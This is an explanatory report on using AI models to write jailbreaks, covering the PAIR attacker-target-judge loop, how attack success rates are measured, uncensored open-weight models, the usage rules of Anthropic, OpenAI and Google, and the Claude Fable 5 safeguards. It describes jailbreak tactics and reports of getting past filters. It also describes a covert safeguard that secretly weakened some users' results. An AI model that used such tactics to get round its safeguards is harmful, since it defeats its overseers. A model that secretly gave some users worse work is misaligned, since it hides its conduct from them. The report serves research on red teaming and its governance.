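# Using Closed AI Models to Write Jailbreaks: Provider Rules, Enforcement and Research Access

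## How models are used to write jailbreaks, and what can stop them

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it mostly means searching for inputs that make a model produce text its developer trained it to withhold, such as instructions for weapons or fraud. These inputs are called jailbreaks. People wrote the early ones by hand, which takes time and some inventiveness, but researchers now often use a second language model to write them.

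Many of the most capable models belong to companies that sell access without releasing the models themselves, and a request to write an attack on a language model looks much like the misuse these companies try to prevent. The terms of service may prohibit the request, the model may refuse it, an automatic filter may block it, or the company may suspend the researcher's account. Researchers avoid almost all of these obstacles by running a model on their own machine with its refusals removed.

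### Attacker, target and judge

Automated red teaming of this kind has three roles. The attacker model writes the prompts, the target model receives them, and the judge model scores whether the target's answer counts as a successful jailbreak.

For example, a publisher might run a chatbot that discusses its detective novels and is instructed never to name the murderer. To test that instruction, a tester gives an attacker model the goal of getting the chatbot to reveal the name. The attacker drafts a prompt, perhaps a plain question about who did it. The chatbot, which is the target, replies that it does not give away endings. The judge compares the reply with the goal and returns a 0. The attacker receives the prompt, reply and score, then drafts a new prompt in which the user claims to have finished the book and wants to check a detail of the last chapter. This time the chatbot names the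 gardener as the murderer, the judge returns a 1, and the loop stops.

The best-known version of this loop is PAIR, an algorithm that Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). The attacker keeps the full history of its attempts and writes a short assessment of each new draft, while the target sees each prompt without that history. For each goal, they ran 30 conversations in parallel, each lasting at most three rounds, so the target received at most 90 prompts. Most successes came in the first or second round. Against Vicuna, a small open model, a successful jailbreak took 34 seconds on average and cost about three cents. The main rival method at the time searched for strings of characters by computing on the target's internals, which took about 256,000 queries and a large graphics processor. Newer systems build on the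 same loop. *ATTCK-R* (2026), for instance, adds multi-turn conversations and a memory of tactics that worked before.

PAIR only needs to send text to a model and read the reply, so it is technically possible to use any commercial chatbot as either the attacker or the target.

A judge's score steers the attacker during the attack, and a judge also produces the number that researchers publish afterwards. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used one model to give feedback during the attack and a different, neutral one to score all the answers at the end. Judges can make mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and answers. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 88% of the time. The researchers chose Llama Guard, which agreed 76% of the time and missed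 47% of the real jailbreaks, because it rarely raised a false alarm and because anyone can download it and repeat the experiment.

### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers report the outcome as an attack success rate: the share of attempts, or of tested requests, in which the target gives the harmful answer. The "or" matters a good deal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version as

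$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of harmful requests, $K$ the number of tries allowed for each, $y_{it}$ the target's answer to request $q_i$ on try $t$, and $J$ the judge's verdict. A request counts as broken if any one of its tries succeeds. The industry consortium MLCommons uses the other base. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) the rate is the share of individual responses under attack that the judge classifies as violating. Suppose a tester makes ten tries at each of 100 requests and breaks 50 of the requests exactly once. The rate is 50% by the formula above and 5% by the MLCommons count.

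Allowing more tries can raise the per-request success rate even if the attack itself is no better. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, that chance is about 22% over 25 tries and about 60% over 90. Panfilov and colleagues allowed up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and PAIR allows 90. Real tries are not independent, since the attacker learns from its failures, but more tries still raise the success rate.

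The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded on 96.0% of the 150 pairs of request and model when the judge only looked for stock phrases of refusal, but on 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes did not answer the request, and for one target, 31 of the 50 selected answers just translated it back into English. The team also sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. The phrase-matching judge counted every request as a successful jailbreak, while the stricter one counted half. A success rate therefore means little without the rate for the same requests with no attack, which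 MLCommons asks for. The samples are small, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Comparing two attacker models requires the same target, requests, number of tries and judge. Even then, a judge whose error rate differs between targets or attack methods will distort the comparison, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out. A closed attacker's success rate in one paper and an open attacker's in another can't settle which model writes better attacks.

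### Closed, open-weight and uncensored models

A language model consists of its weights, the numbers fixed in training that turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a range of ways in which developers share their models. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, the public can use it through an app, send it requests from their own programs, or adjust it somewhat on the company's servers. Models shared in any of these ways are called "closed". The ones that matter here are those that outsiders can use, but only through the owner's service and under the owner's terms.

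An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. It isn't necessarily open source, because the developer may withhold the training data and code and may attach conditions to the licence, as Meta does with its Llama models. Once the weights are released, the developer can't recall them or force a fix on people who have a copy. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

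Developers of open-weight models usually train them to refuse harmful requests too, but anyone who has the weights can alter them. An uncensored model, also called "unlocked" or "abliterated", is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) specifies that the alteration removes the refusal behaviour trained into the weights, not any external filter around the model. Researchers don't have to make these models themselves, since 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. That figure counts repositories sorted by an automated classifier, so the number of distinct models may be lower.

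Panfilov and colleagues write that models with safety training typically refuse to take part in red teaming, so earlier studies mostly used attackers with little of it. They wanted to compare attackers by general ability, and a capable model that refused would have looked weak. They therefore unlocked 22 open-weight models and used only those as attackers, with closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic serving solely as targets. They found that more capable attackers succeed more often, so the results depend on which models researchers can use.

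### Four barriers to a closed attacker

A researcher who would rather use a closed model to write the attacks faces four separate obstacles.

The provider's usage policy lists forbidden uses and binds every customer through the terms of service. The policy can't block a request by itself, so a customer can break it without noticing, and the model may comply.

A model's own refusals are trained into its weights, and this training may also make it worse at writing jailbreaks. In 2023, Chao and colleagues used three models to attack Vicuna on 100 harmful requests. The open model Mixtral succeeded on 88, Vicuna itself on 78, and the closed GPT-3.5 on 69, with GPT-3.5 needing nearly three times as many queries per success as Mixtral. The team suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training was part of the reason, but they also thought open models were easier to hold to the required output format, and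 they did not test the two explanations separately. The comparison also covers only one closed model, now long out of date, and one target that was easy to jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the filters around Claude Fable 5, a model released in 2026, as smaller automated systems that detect certain requests or outputs and pass the request to a less capable model. Anthropic calls the design of its blocking safeguards as a whole "intentionally broad", which implies accepting that some legitimate requests will trigger them. A filter of this kind can distort the results of an attacker loop as well as delay it. If it reroutes only some drafts, two different models have written the attacks, and the success rate doesn't measure either model alone.

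Providers usually act against the account last, and can warn the customer, restrict the service or end it. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of user monitoring separately from content filters and from training a model to refuse, and note that enforcement can inadvertently hinder beneficial safety research.

| Barrier | Closed model | Open-weight model on one's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Terms of service bind every user | Licence conditions may apply, but the developer cannot see the use |
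| Refusal | Stays under the provider's control, apart from any adjustment it lets customers make | Anyone with the weights can remove it |
| Request filter | Runs on the provider's servers | Absent unless the user adds one |
| Account action | The provider can suspend or restrict | There is no account to suspend |

These barriers are independent. Permission under the written rule depends on an agreement between a company and a person, which the model cannot check. It receives only text, and a claim of authorisation in the prompt reads the same whether or not it is true. Unless the provider changes something for that particular account, a researcher with written permission can still get a refusal, and a filter can still block a request that the model would have answered. Getting the model to write an attack does not amount to permission either, and the customer can lose the account even though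 the provider's own model wrote it.

In a passage that appears in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said it was adding technical safeguards against using Claude to develop competing models. Its terms already prohibited this, but the company explained that a rule does little to stop the people most willing to break it. The safeguards would weaken Claude's answers without telling the user. Safeguards can also hinder honest testers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to a weaker model. Nothing in the article suggests that these organisations had broken any rule.

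### Two providers, two sets of terms

The attacker and target models often come from different companies. If both are closed, the researcher needs to satisfy both providers. Suppose OpenAI permits a researcher to attack one of its models, and the researcher wants Claude to write the prompts. OpenAI's permission covers the attack on its model, but Anthropic's rules, refusals, filters and account decisions still apply to the use of Claude. Likewise, Anthropic's permission would not authorise anyone to attack an OpenAI model.

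OpenAI's consent might count in a researcher's favour with Anthropic. Anthropic exempts security research from part of its usage policy if the researcher owns the system under test, has the owner's authorisation or works within an authorised bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. But the exemption appears alongside bans on malware and on attacks that knock computer systems offline, and it is not obvious that "system" was meant to include a language model behind a web service. Even if it was, the exemption would lift only the written rule.

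A closed judge can make a third company's terms of service apply, because the judge has to process the harmful answers to score them. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this inside their loop by using the unlocked attacker as its own judge. If the attacker is uncensored and the judge is downloadable, only the target provider's terms of service apply, and if the target is also open-weight, none do.

### Two questions, and what would answer them

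The number of papers that use open models can't show whether provider rules push academic red teaming toward open attackers, because open models have other advantages: a downloaded model stays the same from year to year, other researchers can rerun the experiment, and the output is easier to control. Better evidence would be researchers reporting that they wanted a closed attacker but gave it up, and whether the reason was a ban, a refusal, a block or a suspension. The specific reason matters. Panfilov and colleagues cite refusals, not the terms of service, and a provider could change its terms without making its model refuse less. Published studies that used closed attackers without trouble would be evidence against such an effect, or at least show that the barriers don't stop everyone. The literature will also undercount abandoned projects, since a team that dropped a project after a suspension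 has no paper reporting it.

The other question is whether access programmes, under which a provider gives approved users credits, looser safeguards or permission to attack a model, could make closed models a workable substitute. That depends first on the programmes' terms. A useful programme would have to cover writing jailbreaks, not only, say, finding bugs in software. It would also have to address all four barriers, apply when the target belongs to another company, and admit academics who intend to publish. Credits alone would not be enough, because the model may still refuse the requests they pay for. Researchers could also test the closed models directly, by running an approved closed model and a good uncensored one against the same targets, with the same judge and number of tries. If the closed model did no better, few researchers would have reason to apply.

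## What the providers' written rules say

The usage rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no clause specifically about attacker models. A researcher has to infer whether Claude may write jailbreaks from clauses about evading safeguards, fraud, hacking and training other models. The answer depends mostly on which model is the target and what happens to the attacks afterwards. It also depends on the date, because the companies often revise their rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, and Google's current general terms of service (2026) took effect on 30 July. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* shows no effective date, and its wording may have changed since 26 November 2026.

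### Four passages in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy applies even to customers who reach Claude through a cloud company or a reseller, and it sorts its prohibitions under headings.

Anthropic's rules on abuse of its own platform forbid users from intentionally bypassing or interfering with guardrails "established within our products" without prior authorisation from Anthropic. The examples include jailbreaking and prompt injection (slipping instructions into material that a model reads). The clause protects only Anthropic's products, so it doesn't cover a jailbreak of ChatGPT, but it protects Claude in any role, including that of attacker. A researcher who tricks Claude into writing attacks after it has refused has bypassed a guardrail in an Anthropic product, even if the attacks are meant for a model on the researcher's own laptop. Plainly asking Claude to help with red teaming bypasses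 nothing if Claude agrees, but falsely claiming authorisation, or rewording a refused request until it goes through, looks much more like a bypass.

The rule on other companies' systems appears under a different heading, which covers fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices. It bars users from using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Read literally, this covers jailbreaking ChatGPT. The surrounding clauses, which deal with phishing, forged documents, pyramid schemes and the like, suggest a narrower meaning. The rule may be aimed at, say, a seller who uses Claude to get banned goods past a marketplace's filter, and not at an academic, who defrauds no one by reporting a weakness.

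The narrow reading has problems, though, because "abusive" is broader than "fraudulent" and the same list includes plagiarism, so the clause covers more than fraud. It also lacks the words "without prior authorization", which appear in the jailbreaking clause. Read literally, it would stop even a researcher whom OpenAI had invited to attack ChatGPT from using Claude to do it. It seems unlikely that Anthropic intended that, and the simplest explanation may be that nobody had red teaming in mind when drafting the clause.

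Anthropic also forbids users to train AI models on Claude's outputs without prior authorisation, for example through distillation (training one model to imitate another). The clause applies to any AI model, even one that doesn't compete with Claude or isn't sold.

The exemption for security research on one's own systems, or with the owner's authorisation, is in another section, on compromising computers and networks. Anthropic announced that section, which took effect on 15 September 2025, in its *Usage policy update* (2025), citing the risk of malware and cyber attacks from models that can act on their own. That rationale is one more reason to doubt that the drafters had chatbots in mind as the systems under test.

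Even if they were, the exemption begins "This section does not prohibit", so it doesn't apply to the other sections. The limit looks deliberate, since Anthropic's surveillance section has its own exemption, which also mentions authorised security research, and the fraud section has none. A researcher with OpenAI's written permission to attack ChatGPT would therefore satisfy the section on computer systems but could still break the clause on other companies' guardrails.

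### OpenAI and Google on evading safeguards

OpenAI forbids the use of its services for "circumventing our safeguards" and for "unsolicited safety testing". Both phrases were already in its *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October of that year. OpenAI defines neither phrase. The first clearly refers to OpenAI's own safeguards, but the second doesn't specify whose models it covers. Most readers would probably assume it covers only tests of OpenAI's models, but it could also cover a researcher who uses a GPT model to test Claude without an invitation from Anthropic.

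OpenAI's contracts add further limits. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals from 1 January 2026, bar users from bypassing safety mitigations and from extracting output automatically. An attacker loop collects output automatically, so running one through a ChatGPT subscription would break these terms. Researchers need the API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model, which falls under OpenAI's business terms. The May 2025 version of the services agreement for these customers repeats the ban on bypassing safety mitigations and also forbids uses that violate "third parties' rights". The clause on third parties is the closest OpenAI comes to Anthropic's clause on other platforms, but it is narrower, because a rival would have to show that a jailbreak infringed one of its rights, not just that it got past a filter.

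OpenAI has no general exception for science. It may grant exceptions case by case after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Each exception applies only to that partner and use, under set conditions. The policy's one example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement work. Under the May 2025 agreement, a signed order form takes precedence over the usage policies, so a university could in principle get its permission written into the order form.

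Different OpenAI customers may also be under different rules. Under the May 2025 agreement, an update does not apply to order forms that both sides signed before OpenAI announced it, unless the law requires the change or the customer takes up a newly launched service. A laboratory whose university signed early in 2026 may therefore still be under the October 2025 usage policies, while a colleague who ordered through an automated page is under the November 2026 version.

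Google's wording is the most explicit of the three. Its general terms forbid "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" of Google's services, except as part of Google's own safety and bug testing programmes. The ban covers adversarial prompting even when it fails. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, forbid developers from trying to bypass the features that block harmful content. They also make developers responsible for choosing suitable safety settings, and Google may review applications that use less restrictive ones. A researcher who wants to use Gemini as an attacker can therefore ask for looser settings without bypassing those features, but the settings may not affect the refusals trained into the model.

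Google's rules also cover attacks on other companies' services. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) prohibits generating content that facilitates the circumvention of safety filters, under a heading against compromising the security of "others' or Google's services". A jailbreak that Gemini writes for use on ChatGPT fits that description well. Google's example, manipulating the model to contravene Google's policies, is about its own models, but the heading is broader.

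Only Google has an exception that mentions science. It may make exceptions to the prohibited use policy on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described this as new language that allows certain academic uses, among others. The word "may" leaves the decision with Google, and the policy gives no procedure for requesting an exception. The exception applies to "these policies", so it probably doesn't cover the ban on jailbreaking in the general terms, which has its own, narrower exception for Google's testing programmes. A scientist who uses Gemini to write attacks on another company's model can at least cite the science exception, but one who attacks Gemini itself has to join a testing programme.

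### Training another model on the outputs

Researchers often want to do more with successful attacks than report them. They can use them to fine-tune an open attacker model, continuing its training so that it writes better attacks, or to train a filter that recognises jailbreaks. Anthropic's ban on training covers both uses. OpenAI's and Google's rules depend partly on the new model's purpose.

OpenAI expanded its rule in November 2026. Customers may not use its models or their outputs to supply training material or signals for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own. The forbidden help includes training data, training tasks, scores, rankings and rewards, as well as selecting or filtering data. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* calls this a clarification of existing restrictions. The October 2025 usage policies had no section on training, but the contracts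 already forbade using outputs to develop competing models, so the description is fair for the basic rule. The detailed list is new, and it matters for red teaming in two ways.

If a GPT model scores the attacks of an open attacker model, and the attacker learns from the scores, the GPT model has supplied a training signal even though it never wrote an attack. OpenAI also applies the restriction when outputs from an evaluation are "later used or supplied" for such training, even if the customer doesn't train the resulting model. A team that publishes thousands of GPT-written jailbreaks for others to study is not obviously supplying them for training, but it can't control what readers do with them, and the policy doesn't settle how much that matters.

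The answer then depends on whether an open attacker counts as a substitute for an OpenAI model. OpenAI doesn't sell a model for writing jailbreaks, and a small model that does nothing else would take no customers from it. But a researcher who trains an open attacker because OpenAI's models refuse to write jailbreaks is plainly building an alternative to them.

OpenAI allows some training on its models' outputs. The November 2026 policy keeps any "Permitted Exception" in the customer's agreement, and the May 2025 agreement defines two. Customers may use outputs to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, if they don't distribute those models or offer them commercially to third parties. They may also use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. A private jailbreak filter trained on GPT-written attacks would qualify under the first exception, but it would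 no longer qualify if its weights were published so that other researchers could check the results. An open attacker model doesn't qualify at all, because it generates text.

Google's general terms restrict model development more broadly than its Gemini API terms. The API terms forbid developing models that compete with services such as the Gemini API. The general terms forbid using AI-generated content from Google's services to develop "machine learning models or related AI technology", with no mention of competition. The service-specific terms take precedence if the two conflict, but it isn't clear that they do, since a customer can obey both by not training any models. If the general rule applies, training an open attacker model on jailbreaks written by Gemini breaks it. "Related AI technology" might also cover an attack tool that involves no training.

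### Four projects with Claude as the attacker

For a researcher with an ordinary Anthropic account and no special permission, what the written rules allow depends on the project. Anthropic may apply them more strictly or more leniently than they are written.

Anthropic's policy forbids using Claude to write attacks on Claude. The clause on guardrails explicitly covers jailbreaking and allows it only with prior authorisation, but the policy gives no procedure for obtaining that. Anthropic separately forbids "sustained and needless" abuse of its models. A long series of hostile prompts might resemble such abuse, but research has a purpose and so shouldn't count as needless. Some tests of Claude-based products probably fall outside the ban on jailbreaking. In the earlier example of the publisher's chatbot, the publisher made the rule against naming the murderer, and the name of a fictional gardener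 is not a harmful output. If that chatbot ran on Claude, testing it would not obviously bypass a guardrail that Anthropic had established.

Attacks on another company's model are harder to classify. If that company has not agreed, the literal wording forbids the project, because the researcher would be using Claude to bypass another service's guardrails and usually its terms. A researcher could argue that the fraud heading limits the clause, but relying on that would be risky. If the company has agreed, the position is unclear. The researcher is then complying with the other company's terms, so only the word "guardrails" still applies, and the security exemption, which would fit the situation well, is in a different section from the clause. Letting the loop choose its own tactics does not help the researcher, because Anthropic holds users responsible for the actions their agents take through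 connected systems. Those actions presumably include the prompts an automated attacker sends to ChatGPT.

Jailbreak research is easiest to justify when the target is an open model on the researcher's own machine. The model isn't an Anthropic product, and a downloaded file is hard to describe as another company's platform or service. If the section on computer systems applies at all, the exemption for systems "you own or operate" fits. So nothing in the policy forbids the project, provided the researcher doesn't trick Claude into taking part. Renting the same model from a hosting company changes this, because the host is a service with its own terms. Testing the finished prompts on ChatGPT also changes it, because that is an attack on another company's model.

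Running the target locally doesn't remove the content rules either. In a loop like PAIR, Claude may receive a weapon recipe from the target along with an instruction to improve the question that produced it. Anthropic forbids using Claude to design or produce weapons. A researcher measuring a target's refusals is doing neither, but the text passing through Claude may look much the same as if they were.

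Anthropic forbids using Claude's attacks to train an open attacker model without prior authorisation, even for non-commercial purposes and wherever the target model runs. Its position on some related practices is less certain. A researcher might paste a few of Claude's attacks into an open model's prompt as examples, which changes no weights and so is not training in the usual sense. Another might publish the attacks, and someone else might then train on them. Anthropic's clause covers those who use the outputs for training, but it has no equivalent to OpenAI's language about supplying outputs to others.

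Replacing Claude with an OpenAI model or Gemini changes several of the answers.

| Project | Claude as attacker | OpenAI model as attacker | Gemini as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the same provider's model | Forbidden without prior authorisation | Forbidden without an approved exception | Forbidden outside Google's testing programmes |
| Attacks on another company's model | Forbidden on the literal wording; unclear if that company agrees | Unclear, because "unsolicited safety testing" has no stated owner; apparently allowed if that company agrees | Forbidden, with a possible scientific exception |
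| Attacks on an open model on the researcher's machine | Not forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, though the ban on circumventing "safety filters" is loosely worded |
| Attacks used to train an open attacker | Forbidden without prior authorisation | Unclear; depends on whether the attacker is a substitute for OpenAI's models | Forbidden under the general terms; unclear under the API terms |

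OpenAI's policy also permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", which seems to cover red teaming a local model. But this probably doesn't override the ban on unsolicited safety testing elsewhere in the policy, because the permission is in the section on training and applies "within these boundaries".

The written rules give researchers little reason to switch to an open attacker model in most cases. A team that attacks ChatGPT with an uncensored model instead of Claude is still subject to OpenAI's bans on circumvention and unsolicited testing, and the rules don't forbid using Claude against a local model. Switching removes a written obstacle in two situations. One is when the target's owner has agreed to the testing and only Anthropic's clause on other platforms stands in the way. The other is when the team wants to train on the attacks. The rules give the strongest reason to switch in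 the training case, because a team can generate attacks with a downloaded model and fine-tune on them without a closed provider's permission.

### Licences of open models

Open models can carry restrictions too. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, from September 2024, forbids users to intentionally circumvent or remove safety measures. On its face, this rules out making an uncensored Llama 3.2, the step that gets the model to write attacks, and it could even cover jailbreaking an unaltered copy at home. Meta's Llama 2 licence forbade using the model's outputs to improve other language models. Since Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta has allowed this, but anyone who distributes a model trained that way has to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

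Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Some earlier Qwen models came under Alibaba's own licence, which requires anyone distributing a model trained on their outputs to give credit. For a laboratory that wants to alter an attacker model, train it further and publish the result, Qwen3 is the simpler choice legally. A team that does this with Llama is relying partly on Meta being unable to see what happens on the team's machines. That may be enough in practice, but a university's lawyers might not like it, and Meta could learn of the alteration from the published paper.

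### Sanctions, and what a block means

If Anthropic suspects that a user may have violated the policy, it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. It also forbids using a different account to get around a ban and giving access to someone it has banned. A colleague who lends an account to a suspended researcher therefore breaks the policy too, so one suspension could lead to others in a small laboratory.

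OpenAI warns that people who break or circumvent its rules may lose access or face other penalties, and it offers an appeal. Under the May 2025 agreement, it makes reasonable efforts to notify business customers before suspending them but may skip the notice where necessary. Neither party is normally liable for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer loses that protection if it breaks the agreement's restrictions, including the one on bypassing safety mitigations. Liability is still capped at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or the customer's duty to cover third-party claims against OpenAI over a use that violated the agreement. If a rival sued OpenAI over jailbreaks that a GPT model had written, the university running the experiment could in principle have to pay.

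Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the company uses automated systems and human review to look for misuse, including prompt injection. Google notifies users of confirmed violations, and repeated ones may lead to restrictions on its generative AI products, the whole Google account, or both. The general terms also allow Google to suspend access or delete the account for material or repeated breaches. Google promises advance notice and a chance to respond where reasonably possible, and users can appeal. A researcher who uses one Google account for Gemini experiments, email and files could lose access to all three. Google also logs prompts and responses from paying API customers for a limited time to detect violations, so an attacker loop leaves a record.

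These texts describe the companies' powers but not how often the companies use them against researchers. Anthropic notes that a block by one of its filters "does not by itself indicate a violation", so a researcher whose request fails has no reason to conclude from that alone that the project broke the rules. But Anthropic doesn't promise to ignore blocks when it decides whether an account looks suspicious, and an attacker loop that drafts hundreds of jailbreaks could trigger a great many of them in an afternoon. For some work that its filters affect, Anthropic offers verification programmes with adjusted safeguards. The policy names two, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

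## Request filters: the launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards so far, and changed those safeguards several times over the next few months. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 and differs from it only in having more safeguards. Only a small number of vetted partners can use Mythos 5.

### What Anthropic launched, and why

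In its launch post, Anthropic described classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic was most worried about software attacks. It believed the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A hospital's security team and a criminal may send the same question. Anthropic also expected criminals to try hard to get past the filters because they stood to make money. In biology, it had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It widened the block because it feared well-resourced attackers and because its newest models could do real laboratory science. Without specific training, these models were better than specialised ones at predicting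 how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so its filters also block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the filter should reach only the harmless material in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. It could have delayed the release until the filters were more precise, but it preferred to make the rest of the model's abilities available sooner. It also argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better than a refusal.

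Pre-release tests gave this approach some support, though the results come from Anthropic. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that removes the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made some progress towards one in a short trial.

### The safeguard that users could not see

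The launch post did not mention a fourth safeguard, which weakened Claude's help with developing competing models. Anthropic described it only in the system card, a safety document of more than 300 pages. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post by someone who works on AI safety, reprints the passage. The safeguard targeted tasks such as building the infrastructure that trains large models. Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on them by modifying the user's prompt, steering the model's internal computations or slightly adjusting its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

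Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe this risk was.

Researchers and policy experts objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, includes several of their complaints. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a pretext for monopoly. In a post on Interconnects, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was within its rights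 to block cybersecurity and biology requests openly, and asked why it had not treated AI research the same way.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author asked friends in safety research whether the safeguard would affect their work, and almost none could tell. Studies of how to train safer models use much of the same code and methods as frontier development. The piece credits user complaints about mistakes with making Anthropic's earlier filters more precise, but users can't report mistakes by a filter they can't see.

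The same author also gave the best argument for secrecy. Programs that search for jailbreaks learn from each failure, and a notice that a filter has fired is a much clearer signal than a slightly worse answer. But this reasoning would apply at least as well to cyberattacks and bioweapons, where Anthropic had chosen visible filters, and the author could not explain the difference.

Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the launch. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the new classifiers. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the change on 11 June: a flagged request about frontier development now goes visibly to an Opus model, as in the other three areas. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the system card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought Anthropic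 had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but was mistaken to hide the restriction. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

### Suspension and redeployment

People soon claimed that the filters had failed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, published what he said were forbidden answers from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that he had got past only the model's own refusals, not the separate classifiers, and that the answers contained only public information.

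The US government acted on a different report, in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

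Anthropic agreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, although it said it had reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

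The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That rate covers one known technique and does not measure how well the classifier would block new ones. Anthropic also said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how many more.

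### How often the filters block harmless requests

Anthropic's launch and redeployment figures do not include a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks by mistake. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to Opus. The rest include both correct and mistaken blocks, and one session can contain many requests. The 0.03% estimate for the hidden safeguard was a forecast of how much traffic it would affect, made before Anthropic changed the method.

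Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* ranks false-positive rates without giving figures. As of September 2026, the rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier model development, which implies that they were higher for cybersecurity. The page also tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks.

User complaints give examples of the filters' mistakes. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news report from the launch period, mentions a refusal to help edit a security architect's résumé and an immunologist's complaint that the word "cancer" triggered the biology filter. After the hidden safeguard became visible, a commenter on the post about silent safeguards described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. These anecdotes don't show how often the filters make mistakes,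 and some may be out of date because Anthropic rewrote and retrained the biology classifier in August to allow more harmless uses.

### Whether the filters cover writing jailbreaks

The help page and the system card's list of new safeguards both describe four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier model development. Neither mentions attacks on other AI systems, so a researcher who wants Fable 5 to write jailbreaks can't tell from them whether the filters will intervene.

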